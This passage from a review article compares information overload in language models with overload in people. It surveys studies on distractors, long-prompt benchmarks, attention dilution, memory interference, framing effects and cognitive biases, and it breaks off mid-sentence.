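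A simple remedy supports the view that length itself lowered accuracy. The researchers had Mistral copy out the relevant facts and then solve the problem in a fresh, short prompt. On school maths problems padded with about 26,000 tokens of essays, this raised its accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%, close to the 70.6% it scored with no filler. Whatever caused the loss, it wasn't information overload in the ordinary sense, because accuracy also fell when the filler was blank space, which contains no information.

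Two other studies found little harm from length. Adapala (2025), in *Cognitive Load Limits in Large Language Models*, built a test called ICE from questions that require combining facts from several passages. Gemini 2.0 Flash got 85% right with only the relevant passages and 82% when Adapala padded them with neutral text, such as sentences from old books. When he mixed in passages from unrelated documents until 80% of the material was irrelevant, accuracy fell to 72%. He concludes that the harm comes from irrelevance rather than length.

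That conclusion goes too far, because the padding was irrelevant too. The unrelated documents may have done more damage because they looked more like the real sources, or because of their position in the prompt. The ICE results don't contradict the masking experiment either. Du and colleagues also found Gemini 2.0 fairly robust to blank space, and the small open models, whose performance dropped most with length in their tests, scored 0% on ICE even without filler, so adding it couldn't lower their scores. GPT-4o's score fell from 65% to 55% on ICE, but many of its replies broke off before the final answer.

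Ponnusamy, Chandran and Hossain (2026), in *Context Discipline and Performance Correlation*, put 15,000 words of irrelevant text in front of 200 general-knowledge questions. Llama 3.1 70B made four mistakes instead of three, and Qwen1.5 14B made five instead of two. The questions were very easy for these models, which could answer them from training without using the text. The main effect was on speed, since Llama took about eight times as long to answer.

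### Irrelevant text and similar text

Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, compared several kinds of distraction on the same problems. Their benchmark, CogLoadBench, keeps each problem fixed and changes only its presentation, which is what psychologists call extraneous load. It has three kinds of problem:

- Maths problems are short stories, such as one in which Julia starts with 276 tarts, gives away four sets of 11, gets 19 back and loses 10.
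- Chain problems describe invented materials that turn into one another (Wesalu becomes Wigaha, Wigaha becomes Huna, and so on) and ask what the last one came from.
- Analogy problems show how a short code changes, for example from "ho" to "!ho", and ask the model to apply the same change to a new code.

In the maths and chain problems, the prompt repeats one question at the end and tells the model to answer only that one. The table shows average accuracy for five open models with between 4 and 14 billion parameters, on 200 problems of each kind:

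| Change to the prompt | Maths | Chains | Analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| From no other problems to 9 unrelated ones | 89.3% → 87.8% | 93.3% → 93.8% | 75.5% → 41.9% |
| From no other problems to 49 unrelated ones | 89.3% → 75.3% | 93.3% → 78.6% | not tested |
| From unrelated to similar problems, same number | 87.8% → 79.7% | 93.8% → 97.8% | 52.3% → 21.0% |
| Lines shuffled within each problem | 89.5% → 76.3% | 97.9% → 95.4% | 49.7% → 29.0% |
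| All lines shuffled together | 89.5% → 55.1% | 97.9% → 83.7% | 49.7% → 18.5% |

On maths, adding nine unrelated problems lowered scores by 1.5 points, and making those nine similar to the target lowered them by another 8. If the target is about Julia's scones, for example, a similar problem might be about Julia's cookies, so a model can easily pick up the wrong numbers. Similarity did no harm in the chain problems, where every material has its own invented name and the question points to the right chain. Distractors therefore seem to hurt most when the model could mistake them for the information it needs.

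The analogy results are the least trustworthy, even though the effect looks most dramatic there. Each distractor shows a different rule, and when the distractors come from the same subject as the target, little in the prompt indicates which rule the new code should follow. The models scored 21%, while picking at random from the three permitted rules would have scored about 33%. Some of the fall may come from the question becoming ambiguous.

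*Lost in the Noise* (2026), a study of reasoning models, agrees with the maths results. It reports that as distractors became more similar to the relevant material, accuracy fell consistently and the models wrote longer reasoning. Longer distractors did not lengthen the reasoning, so the extra writing seems to come from confusion rather than the amount of text.

Gupta and colleagues also tested real documents with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two Qwen3 models. Some questions asked for a clause from a legal contract and others were about a research paper. The researchers scored the answers with F1, which measures how far the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one:

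$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Here $P$ is the share of the model's words that belong to the correct answer, and $R$ is the share of the correct answer's words that the model gave. If the correct answer has 10 words and the model gives 15 words, including 9 of those 10, $P$ is 0.6, $R$ is 0.9 and F1 is 0.72, or 72 points.

Adding 49 passages from other contracts cut the average score by 26.9 points, from 74.4 to 47.5. Adding six other research papers cut the average by 22.0 points, from 45.7 to 23.7. Leading models also did worse on the contracts, with GPT-5 losing about 28 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 24. Similar passages again did more harm than random ones. GPT-5 scored about the same with four similar passages (50.1) as with 19 random ones (49.5).

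The contract result is surprisingly large for a prompt of only about 5,000 words (50 passages of about 100 words each). One possible reason is that contracts share many clauses. If a question asks which law governs the agreement, a random passage from another contract may contain an equally good answer that the scoring counts as wrong. The researchers describe removing such passages from the similar distractors but not from the random ones, so part of the 26.9 points may not be a failure of the models.

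### Putting the facts out of order

On the maths problems, accuracy fell most when the researchers reordered the lines without adding any. Each prompt held ten problems. Shuffling the lines within each problem reduced accuracy from 89.5% to 76.3%, and shuffling the lines of all ten problems together reduced it to 55.1%. Every line kept a label showing its problem and original position, so a careful reader could have sorted them. In the published examples, the steps are additions and subtractions, which give the same total in any order. The prompts contained every fact the models needed, but the models often failed to bring the right ones together.

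Even Qwen3 14B, the best of the five models on these problems, fell from 98% to 65%. The prompts allowed only a brief explanation before the answer, so the result doesn't cover models that can work through a problem at length.

A small change of wording had a similar effect on the chain problems. Replacing the name of one material with "the latter" lowered accuracy from 91.3% to 54.4%. Giving the models a second job, such as counting how often the word "the" appeared, lowered accuracy by only 2 points on the chains and 6 on the maths.

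People would probably find shuffled problems harder as well. Gupta and colleagues draw on the psychology of learning and attention to predict how people would do on each of their tests, but they had no human participants. Their results therefore show that poor presentation lowers models' accuracy, but not whether it affects people in the same pattern. A person might, for instance, take longer over ten shuffled maths problems without making more mistakes.

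### How well do newer models handle long prompts?

In 2023, Liu, Lin and colleagues reported that models used a document poorly when it was in the middle of a long prompt and better when it was at the start or end. They called this effect "lost in the middle", and it became the best-known evidence that models can't use everything they are given.

This position bias has largely disappeared in later models on the original kind of test. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 20 documents, only one of which held the answer, and tested that document in five positions. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 6.8 for Qwen3 1.7B, a much smaller model. In Arabic, DeepSeek-V4 had a gap of 6.2 points. Even the smallest gaps probably overstate the effect, because the best and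 worst of five scores will differ somewhat by chance. With 500 questions for each position, 2 points is about ten questions.

Twenty documents is a short prompt for a 2026 model, and some models now accept about a million tokens. Finding a single fact has become easy at such lengths. *LEAPS* (2026), a benchmark for long prompts, reports that simple recall is "mostly saturated" at 512,000 tokens, meaning that models score too close to perfect to be told apart. It argues that several popular harder tests also measure only recall. That is debatable for at least one of them, LongBench v2, which *TrajLong* (2026) describes as a test of understanding and reasoning over documents, conversations and code.

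On harder tasks, models still get worse as the input grows. *ATLAS* (2026) tested 26 models at lengths from 8,000 to a million tokens. Most declined steadily up to 128,000 tokens. Beyond that, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 kept declining gradually, while others dropped suddenly. GLM-4.7 fell from 30.1 points at 128,000 tokens to 7.0 at 256,000, and Claude Opus 4.5 lost 12 points over the same range.

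Length and difficulty also seem to worsen each other's effects. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and others on tasks of about 128,000 tokens or more. The leading models did well on several of the basic versions, but every model's accuracy collapsed as the tasks got harder.

The newest results are less clear. *GraphNIAH* (2026) tests reasoning about networks of linked items inside very long texts. As the text grew from 200,000 to 922,000 tokens, scores for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna stayed between 38% and 44%, while those for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 71% to 60%. Neither change was statistically significant, but the test was too small to show that length no longer matters, since even an 11-point fall could have been due to chance. It made little difference whether the filler text was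 essays, code or Wikipedia articles.

### Does relevant information first help and then hurt?

The inverted U found in people describes the effect of adding information relevant to the decision, such as a detergent's price and strength. Most tests of language models add irrelevant material instead, so they can show only the downward half of the curve.

One result in CogLoadBench resembles information overload, with accuracy rising before it falls. Average accuracy on the chain problems rose from 93.3% with no other chains to 96.2% with four, then fell to 78.6% with 49. But the added chains were irrelevant, and nearly all of the rise came from Llama 3.1 8B, which improved from 80% to 93.5%, perhaps because the extra chains showed it what such a problem looks like. Two of the other models improved slightly, one stayed the same and one got worse.

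Forecasting is a better test, because news articles can be relevant without settling the question. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) asked small models for the probability of each of 500 events whose outcomes were already known, with and without news articles from before the forecast date. Adding articles worsened Qwen2.5 7B's Brier score from 0.159 to 0.250 (lower is better) and raised its calibration error from 18 to 34 points.

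Almost all of that error came from forecasts that were too high. The model's average forecast rose from 33% to 49% with the articles, although only 15% of the events happened. Lu and Zhang suggest that the model treats any article on the topic as strong evidence. The articles did contain some useful information, since the model became slightly better at giving higher probabilities to events that happened than to those that didn't. Its Brier score also improved, to 0.222, when it made a separate forecast from each article and took the median, so reading the articles together caused part of the harm.

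These forecasts don't show an inverted U either. The Brier score was already worse with articles than without them, and the researchers didn't assign different numbers of articles to the same question. They report that the average forecast rose from 20% when no article passed the model's relevance filter to 46% when three to five did, but events that get more coverage may differ from those that get little. The models were also weak forecasters, all scoring worse than the 0.127 they would have got by answering 15% every time.

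*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) compared giving models only the latest news item with giving them every item so far, in order. The full history did not consistently help. For two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, it often made their forecasts less likely to move in the same direction as a human reference.

None of these experiments repeats Jacoby's detergent study with a model as the shopper. Li, Chen and colleagues gave simulated shoppers growing numbers of options, but they measured whether the shoppers accepted an offer, not whether they chose well.

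### Limiting how much models and people can read

In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) varied the amount of relevant information and also collected human answers. Each scenario offered a safe option and a gamble. In one, an outbreak threatens 600 people, and the choice is between saving 200 for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. Another version described the safe option as 400 certain deaths. Seven cards gave more detail, such as the cost, timing and worst case, and the researchers let each model read none of them, or up to two, three or four, before it chose.

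Neither option is correct, so the study measures the framing effect rather than accuracy. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often each model chose the safe option when the wording described gains than when it described losses. A model unaffected by the wording would score about 0.

| Model | No cards | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
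| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

Two cards reduced the bias in Qwen3 and GPT-4o-mini, and four brought some or all of it back. This is the closest result to an inverted U, but only two of the six models showed it, and overload is not the only explanation. A higher limit changes which cards a model reads as well as how many. Most of the cards also give reasons against the gamble, so they can shrink the gap by pushing the model towards the safe option whatever the wording. The first column isn't fully comparable with the others, because models with no cards answered in one step, while models with cards first had to choose which to open.

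The 198 students could open up to four cards in each scenario. When they opened none or one, they chose the safe option 69% of the time under gain wording and 49% under loss wording. When they opened two or more, there was no clear gap. But the students chose how many cards to open, the loss scenarios always came last, and each scenario had only one wording. The difference could therefore come from the topic, tiredness or the kind of student who opens more cards.

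The students opened no cards or only one in 41% of their decisions, while the models nearly always opened as many as the limit allowed. The instructions explain part of this difference, because a model that named no card had to try again. Still, the students behaved like the people in Jacoby's cereal study, who looked up very little of the available information. People often avoid overload by not reading. The models could also have read less, but they rarely did.

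### Simulated people who report feeling overloaded

Researchers also use models to play people who have too much to read. Dai and Liu (2026), in *Decision and Support Mechanisms under Platform Information Overload*, had a DeepSeek model play 90 applicants to Chinese universities. Each simulated applicant ranked eight programmes from a list of 414, revised the ranking after advice from a parent and a teacher, and then read 20 real online items about applications. Reported anxiety then rose by 0.31 on a seven-point scale, from 4.64 to 4.96. Dai and Liu also scored the quality of the rankings against real admission cutoffs that the model never saw. This score changed by only 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1 after the applicants read the items.

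The anxiety ratings are weak evidence of overload. A model told to play an applicant and given 20 items about a stressful decision is likely to write what such an applicant would say, and nothing outside the model can confirm the rating. A fall in accuracy would be stronger evidence, because the correct answer doesn't depend on what the model writes about itself. Accuracy didn't fall here, so by that measure there was no overload.

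People's self-reports can also be misleading. Jacoby's shoppers felt better as their choices got worse. The simulated applicants reported feeling worse, but their choices stayed about the same.

Dai and Liu explain why extra reading might not help with a simple formula for the number of useful items that reach a decision:

$$E = \rho\,\min(N, K)$$

Here $N$ is the number of items supplied, $K$ is the number the reader can attend to, and $\rho$ is the share that is relevant. If a reader can attend to 5 items and 40% are relevant, the reader takes in 2 useful items on average, whether 10 items are supplied or 100. The formula therefore predicts that adding items eventually stops improving decisions but doesn't make them worse, although sorting the items takes more and more effort. The simulated applicants reported using about 2 of the 9 useful items they received. But Dai and Liu never varied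 the length of the feed, so their experiment can't show where the benefit stops or whether it later reverses.

### Does confidence fall as distractors are added?

A well-calibrated model should become less confident as distractors make it less accurate. There is little evidence on whether this happens, and most of it concerns computed probabilities rather than stated confidence.

*Lost in the Noise* added as many as ten misleading documents, or distractors, to each question and measured the entropy of the model's output. Entropy is higher when the model spreads its probability over many possible next words. It rose steadily with the number of distractors, so the models' probabilities reflected the extra difficulty to some extent. Gupta and colleagues found almost no such signal in their five small models. Entropy was no better than chance at telling prompts with many distractors from prompts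 with few (AUROC 0.49), and barely better at detecting similar distractors (0.53). *Lost in the Noise* measured entropy only at the ten most uncertain points in each answer, while Gupta and colleagues averaged it over the whole reply, which could hide a few very uncertain points.

Neither result shows what a model would say if a user asked how sure it was. The forecasting study did collect stated probabilities, which became less accurate when the models read the news. Sánchez's test of document search also found overconfidence, but it doesn't isolate the effect of distractors.

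*CaliDist* (2026) uses distraction to adjust a model's confidence. It adds misleading material to a question, such as an authoritative-sounding claim that another answer is right, and lowers the model's confidence if its response changes. This improves calibration, which suggests that a model's original confidence doesn't fully reflect how easily a distractor could change its answer.

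## Is overload in a model the same thing as overload in a person?

Overload in a model is mostly different from overload in a person. People lose information because working memory holds only a few items at a time. A model keeps every word of its context available, and its errors arise when it has to pick out the right words and use them. The two are most alike when similar items compete with one another, which causes mistakes in both people and models.

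### Memory and context

*Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (Wang, Tomlin and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 people with nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on ten memory tasks. In one task, people saw digits one at a time and had to repeat them. They managed 6.88 digits on average, while every model repeated up to 20 digits perfectly. The models were also close to perfect on the other nine tasks, such as answering questions about a map or a story they could no longer see.

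Telling the models to imitate people with limited memories changed little on most tasks. Their scores became closer to people's only when the researchers made them write notes into a store with four entries and answer from those notes alone. Even then, the models didn't always forget the same things as people. The researchers had to add the human limit from outside, which is good evidence that the models didn't already have it.

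Extra text therefore can't push earlier text out of a model's memory, as long as everything fits in the context. Overload must instead arise when the model uses the text.

### How attention divides its weight

A model draws on earlier words through a process called attention. For each word it handles, one attention step works like this:

1. The model gives every word so far a score $s$ for how relevant it is to the current one.
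2. It raises $e$ (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which makes every value positive and exaggerates the differences.
3. It divides each value by the total, so that the resulting weights add up to 1.
4. It averages the information stored at those words, using the weights, and passes the result on.

The second and third steps together are called softmax:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

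Because the weights add up to 1, every word that gains weight takes it from the others. Suppose that one relevant word scores 5 and $n$ irrelevant words score 0. The relevant word's weight is:

$$w = \frac{e^5}{e^5 + n}$$

Since $e^5$ is about 148, the weight is 0.60 with 100 irrelevant words, 0.13 with 1,000 and 0.015 with 10,000. The relevant word is still just as relevant, but it contributes less and less to the average. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves more generally that if the scores stay within fixed limits, every item's weight must eventually shrink in proportion to $1/n$.

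The calculation leaves out several things that real models do, so dilution may explain overload less well than it seems to. First, the scores can change. To keep a weight of 0.60 among 10,000 irrelevant words, the relevant word needs a score of about 9.6 instead of 5, because the lead it needs grows only with the logarithm of $n$.

*Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) shows the difference this makes on a task with tables of cards. The experiment varied the temperature of attention, a number that divides the scores before the second step. Lower temperatures make attention sharper. This temperature is separate from the one that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. The fixed temperature that worked best for tables of 8 cards failed from 48 cards onwards. A temperature that fell as the logarithm of the number of competitors rose gave the right answer at every size tested, up to 364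 cards.

Second, a language model has many attention heads, arranged in layers, and each head computes its own weights. One head can spread its weight over a whole document while another puts nearly all its weight on a single name. Third, a small weight on the relevant word isn't always harmful. If the irrelevant words contribute almost nothing, or their contributions cancel out, a later layer can still use the relevant word's contribution. Dilution limits a single attention step with bounded scores, but it doesn't predict how much accuracy a whole model will lose.

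Dilution also can't explain the masking experiment by Du and colleagues. Their mask gave the filler no weight, so the filler took none away from the relevant words, but accuracy still fell.

### Position and short training texts

The masked filler still changed where the facts and the question appeared in the prompt, so performance may have dropped because those positions were rare in training. Most training texts are short, so models get little training in connecting a question to a fact tens of thousands of words earlier.

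A second experiment in *Attention at Absolute Zero* shows how short training examples can cause failures at greater lengths. A small network trained to pick the highest-priority item from sets of at most 16 was correct only 36.3% of the time on sets of 4,096, even when it had to put all its weight on the highest-scoring item, which prevents dilution. The failure came from small errors in the scores. These did no harm in training because the priorities in a small set are far enough apart, but in a set of thousands, the gaps between neighbouring priorities were smaller than the errors. This demonstrates a possible cause in a very simple network, but it doesn't show how much of a language model's loss of accuracy comes from short training texts.

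Position can also matter because causal masking lets each word draw only on the words before it. Far more words can therefore draw on the start of a prompt than on its end, which may give early words too much influence. This may partly explain the "lost in the middle" effect.

### Interference between similar items

Interference is the best-supported explanation for the errors models make when a prompt contains several similar items. In *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, Gong (2026) tested it directly against another explanation, imprecise attention, using the N-back task. In this task, people or models see a stream of letters and report whether each one matches the letter $N$ places earlier. People get worse as $N$ grows, and they are often fooled by lures, letters that match one at a nearby but wrong distance.

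The 15 models in the study, which had 70 million to 14 billion parameters, made the same mistakes. At 2-back, the typical model wrongly reported a match for 79% of lures one place away from the target, but for only 4% of other non-matching letters. Their performance also fell as $N$ grew.

Imprecise attention does not seem to explain most of the true matches that models missed. At 2-back, the important heads attended to the wrong place on only 16% of misses. When models mistook a lure for a match, their attention had usually gone to the lure, as expected of heads that search for a matching letter. Even then, the models' internal activity contained the information needed to reject the lure. A simple classifier reading that activity separated true matches from 2-back lures almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00, while the models' own answers scored 0.63.

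Gong then changed each suspected cause and measured the effect in $d'$, the distance between a model's responses to matches and non-matches in units of their spread. A $d'$ of 0 is chance. Sharpening the attention of the three most important heads raised $d'$ by only 0.05, while partly erasing the identity of the other letters raised it by 0.60. With the other letters partly erased, the largest model did better at 3-back than it had at 2-back without the change. The method isn't a practical remedy, because the researcher has to know which letter is the target.

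This is strong evidence for interference on this task. But the prompts held only about a hundred letters, too few for dilution to do much damage, so the experiment can't rule out dilution in a prompt of 30,000 tokens. The limit may also be disappearing, because the newer models Wang and colleagues tested were close to perfect at up to 3-back.

*Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that even a two-layer transformer, a very small version of the network behind most language models, can learn working memory tasks perfectly, so the network's design doesn't make errors inevitable. Pretrained models have learned to store several items in overlapping form, and they must suppress the irrelevant ones to recover the right one.

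### When old information gets in the way

Proactive interference occurs when older information disrupts the recall of newer information, as when someone types last year's password. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested language models for it by giving them a stream of updates. The entry for "visual art" might change from Braque to Pollock to Basquiat to seascape, with updates to 45 other categories mixed in. At the end, the model had to give the latest entry for each category.

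Accuracy fell steadily with the logarithm of the number of updates, and many of the wrong answers were earlier entries for the same category. Stream length wasn't the only cause, since Llama 4 Maverick was almost perfect on the same stream when asked for two categories but got less than 5% right when asked for all 46. But giving 46 answers is also a bigger task than giving two, so this comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of interference.

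In earlier experiments that Wang and Sun cite, people's recall, unlike the models', stopped getting worse after a certain number of updates, and people could discard old information when told to. Telling the models to forget the earlier entries improved their accuracy by less than 10 percentage points at 100 updates. Their errors then clustered around the entries just before the instruction, as if the instruction had marked them for retrieval.

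The researchers got better results by inserting a fake exchange in which the model appeared to have already answered a question about the earlier updates, followed by a new request. Gemini 2.0 Flash then did as well after 150 updates as it had after 30 to 45 without the fake exchange.

*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026) compared this with the opposite problem, retroactive interference, in which new information disrupts the recall of old. The researchers gave 39 models the same streams and asked for either the first entry or the latest one. With 300 entries per category, the models got 25% of the first entries right and 3% of the latest. All 39 were more resistant to retroactive interference overall. In people, new information usually disrupts the recall of old information more than the reverse, although this depends on the procedure.

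The gap between scores for the first and latest entries varied widely among models. OpenAI's o1 had one of the best scores for the first entries but ranked 35th for the latest, while Claude 4.5 Opus did almost equally well on both. Chattaraj and Raj suggest that causal masking gives early words too much influence, but they didn't measure attention, and masking alone wouldn't explain why the gap was so much smaller for Claude than for o1. The test may also have made the first entries easier to find, because they were grouped at the start while the latest ones were scattered among other updates.

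### Is there a single quantity called load?

Wang and Sun think that all their results reflect one limited capacity, like human working memory. Accuracy fell in a similar way when they added updates, had models track more categories or made each entry longer. Adapala also describes a finite capacity that different kinds of load use up until the model fails. But similar declines in accuracy don't prove a shared capacity.

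If a single capacity let models resist both kinds of interference, models that resist one should usually resist the other. Chattaraj and Raj found a correlation of only 0.21 between the two. They tested 39 models, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from slightly negative to about 0.5, and the result is only modest evidence against a single capacity. Larger models were better at resisting retroactive interference but not the other kind. This finding is uncertain because Chattaraj and Raj had to estimate the size of commercial models, and they gave GPT-4.1 and its much smaller version, GPT-4.1 nano, the same number of parameters.

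Gupta and colleagues looked for load inside the models. Their Extraneous Load Score starts with a single pass over the prompt, before the model writes anything. From the model's internal activity they calculate 30 numbers, which describe:

- how strong the activity is
- how concentrated or spread out it is
- how much it changes from one layer to the next
- how closely the activity for the context resembles that for the question.

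A small neural network turns these numbers into a score between 0 and 1. The researchers trained it on pairs of prompts that contained the same problem. They labelled the simpler prompt in each pair 0 and the more awkward prompt 1.

The score isn't just a measure of difficulty, because it hardly changed when only the problem became harder. In one example, "gives away 63 stickers" became "gives away 7 boxes of 9 stickers each". Harder problems cut accuracy by 17 points in maths and 57 in analogies, but the score moved by only +6.1% and −6.2% of the usual gap between simple and awkward presentations.

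But the score may reflect a change in the prompt rather than a burden on the model. Prompt length alone perfectly identifies the prompts with more distractors. In the training labels, similar distractors also count as a heavier load for every kind of problem, even though these distractors made the models slightly more accurate on the chain problems.

A better test is whether the score recognises a kind of load that it hasn't seen. The researchers trained it on four kinds and tested it on the fifth, then repeated the test after adding four pairs of examples of the missing kind. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance:

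| Kind of load left out of training | AUROC with no examples | With four pairs |
|---|---|---|
| More distractors | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Shuffled lines | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| More similar distractors | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Vague references, such as "the latter" | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| A second task | 0.46 | 0.97 |

If all five kinds of load increased one internal quantity, a detector trained on four should recognise the fifth. For three of the five, it did little or no better than guessing. The detector could recognise a second task after training on only four pairs, so the model's activity did contain the relevant information, but in a different form from the other kinds of load. Adding distractors made the activity change more between layers and made the context and question less alike, while adding a second task had the opposite effect on both.

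Gupta and colleagues also tried to reduce load by steering. They found a direction in the model's internal activity along which the predicted load increased, then weakened the activity in that direction while the model read the prompt. Across 12 combinations of model, document type and load, this raised F1 by an average of 0.42 points. Only one of the 12 changes was more than twice its standard error. On the contract questions, 49 extra passages had lowered the two Qwen models' scores by 29 and 26 points, and steering raised them by 0.42 and 0.87 points.

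Such a small gain suggests that the direction mostly reflects awkward prompts rather than causing the errors, although a poor steering method could also explain it. Together with the failures to transfer, this result makes "load" in a model look like a name for several problems that can all lower accuracy. For example, a model that tests well on long prompts may still handle vague references badly.

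Psychologists also haven't settled whether load in people is a single quantity. Adapala acknowledges that they lack reliable scales for separating different kinds of load and disagree about whether those kinds simply add up. Gupta and colleagues ran no matched human study, so their work can't help settle the question.

### Leaving out what the task doesn't mention

People can protect themselves from overload by attending only to what a task requires, but they may then miss something important, a failure called inattentional blindness. In the best-known experiment, people counting basketball passes didn't notice a person in a gorilla suit walk through the game. In a later version, 83% of radiologists searching a chest scan for nodules didn't report a gorilla added to the image, and many had looked straight at it.

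Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, looked for something similar in models. He wrote 64 radiology cases that each described a lung nodule and an unrelated danger, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. When he asked four models for all significant findings, they reported the danger almost every time. When he asked for "a detailed work-up of the nodule", GPT-4o reported the danger in 8% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%.

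Shin also added a star to chest images and asked the models to count pairs of ribs. GPT-4o never mentioned the star, although it nearly always did when asked to describe everything it saw. The test used only 12 images. Two turned out not to be X-rays and two were duplicates, but removing them didn't change the direction of the results.

One objection is that the models were following instructions. Shin replies that instructions cause the human error too, because people miss the gorilla when they have been told to count passes. That is a fair explanation of the omission, but it works less well for his strictest instruction, to report only the nodule and mention nothing else. No model mentioned the danger under that instruction, and doing so would have violated it.

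The reply also leaves out an important difference. People who miss the gorilla are usually surprised to learn it was there. A model that doesn't mention a collapsed lung may have processed the words and produced an answer that kept to the subject. Asking it afterwards wouldn't show whether it had processed them, because it can reread the case, which is still in its context. Researchers would have to examine its internal activity during the first answer, as Gong did for the letters. Shin himself thinks the mechanism probably differs from the human one, since models don't have the same limited attention.

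The omission is dangerous whatever its cause. Across the seven models Shin tested, the gap ranged from minimal to complete. In a trial with 24 cases, a separate open-ended check recovered every omitted finding.

### Same error, same pattern or same cause?

| Finding in models | Same error as people? | Same pattern? | Same cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant text lowers accuracy | Yes, under some conditions | Unknown without matched human tests | Unlikely, since models don't lose the earlier text |
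| Nearby repeats cause mistakes in the N-back task | Yes | Largely, in the models Gong tested | Possible |
| Old entries displace new ones | Yes | No, since people level off and can forget on request | Doubtful |
| A narrow task hides a danger | Yes | Partly, since a narrow instruction brings it on in both | Probably not |

The N-back result is the best candidate for a shared cause, because some psychologists think that interference also limits human working memory. They think people still have the items in memory but confuse them when using them. Xiong and colleagues suggest that brains and models face the same problem of selecting relevant information from competing information, though they could solve it differently.

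Testing that in people is difficult. A wrong answer can come from retrieving the wrong letter or from misusing the right one, and as Gong points out, researchers can't tell which happened from behaviour alone. In a model, he could observe both steps and erase the competing letters, which experimenters can't do in a person's memory.

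## Which other human biases do models show, and which are absent or reversed?

The leading models of 2026 avoid several classic human errors. They use base rates almost perfectly when a problem states the numbers, rarely commit the conjunction fallacy, and show no clear preference for the status quo. But the wording of a choice still sways most of the models tested, and some models become far less accurate when a user suggests a wrong answer. Several models show a slight reversal of hindsight bias. There is too little good evidence to compare the newest models with people on loss aversion or belief bias.

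| Bias | What people do | What recent models do | Human direction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Shift an estimate towards an arbitrary number | The newest barely react to a random number; older and smaller ones often do | Yes in older models, nearly absent in the newest |
| Framing | Choose differently when the same facts sound like gains or losses | Most change their choices, often by a lot | Mostly yes, but one test found the reverse |
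| Base-rate neglect | Overlook how common something is | Almost no error when the numbers are set out | Absent in that format |
| Conjunction fallacy | Rate two things together as likelier than one of them alone | Rare in leading models, commoner in some open ones | Yes, where it occurs |
| Confirmation bias | Favour evidence for what they already believe | From no effect to 43 points of lost accuracy | Yes in some models, though deference may explain it |
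| Sunk cost | Persist with a failing course because of what they have put in | Most are a little slower to leave a dead end | Depends on the test |
| Hindsight bias | Overstate how predictable a known outcome was | Slightly understate it when told to ignore the outcome | Reversed under that instruction |
| Status quo and default effects | Prefer the current or preselected option | No confirmed effect | Absent in the newest test; older ones disagree |
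| Loss aversion | Weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain | Often refuse a favourable gamble | Unclear |
| Belief bias | Accept a bad argument if its conclusion is believable | Reason better about familiar content | Probably yes |
| Omission bias | Judge harm from acting as worse than equal harm from not acting | Lean towards inaction more than people do | Yes, and stronger |

### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT

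Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, gave GPT-3 three famous puzzles by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In the first, a description makes a woman called Linda sound like a feminist, and the question is whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also an active feminist. GPT-3 picked the second option, as people usually do, although it can't be more likely than the first because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

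The second puzzle is whether a small or a large hospital records more days on which over 60% of the babies born are boys. The small one does, because proportions vary more in small samples. GPT-3 answered that the two were about equal, the usual human mistake. But it correctly solved the third puzzle, in which people judging which colour of taxi was in an accident overlook how many taxis of each colour the city has.

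Whether newer language models still showed a human-like bias depended on the version of the model and on the puzzle. In 2023, Hagendorff and colleagues reported that human-like errors of intuition had appeared as language models grew and then disappeared in ChatGPT. But *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (2023) reported such an error in the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT, using a variant of the Linda problem that asked whether a woman was more likely to be an artist or an artist who likes to read. ChatGPT chose the second, less probable option in 18 of 20 attempts, compared with 10 of 20 people.

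### Eight biases in 45 models

In the broadest survey since then, Knipper and colleagues tested 45 models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7, on eight biases. On average, the models gave the answer that fits the bias in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases. Larger models were generally less biased. Adding background to a prompt reduced most of the biases but made models more likely to blame someone's behaviour on their character.

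The survey didn't subtract the answers to a neutral version of each question, so these percentages measure something different from the bias score. A figure of 40% doesn't by itself show a human-like bias, because a model that picked at random between two options would give the "biased" one half the time.

Some of the biased answers are also reasonable. In one example, the model meets an electrician and a therapist, one in overalls and the other in dress trousers and a shirt, and has to say who the therapist is. Knipper and colleagues count choosing the well-dressed person as representativeness bias, which means judging by resemblance to a stereotype. But clothing is evidence. Suppose that half of electricians wear overalls and only 5% of therapists do, and that everyone else dresses smartly. The ratio of the two possibilities is then

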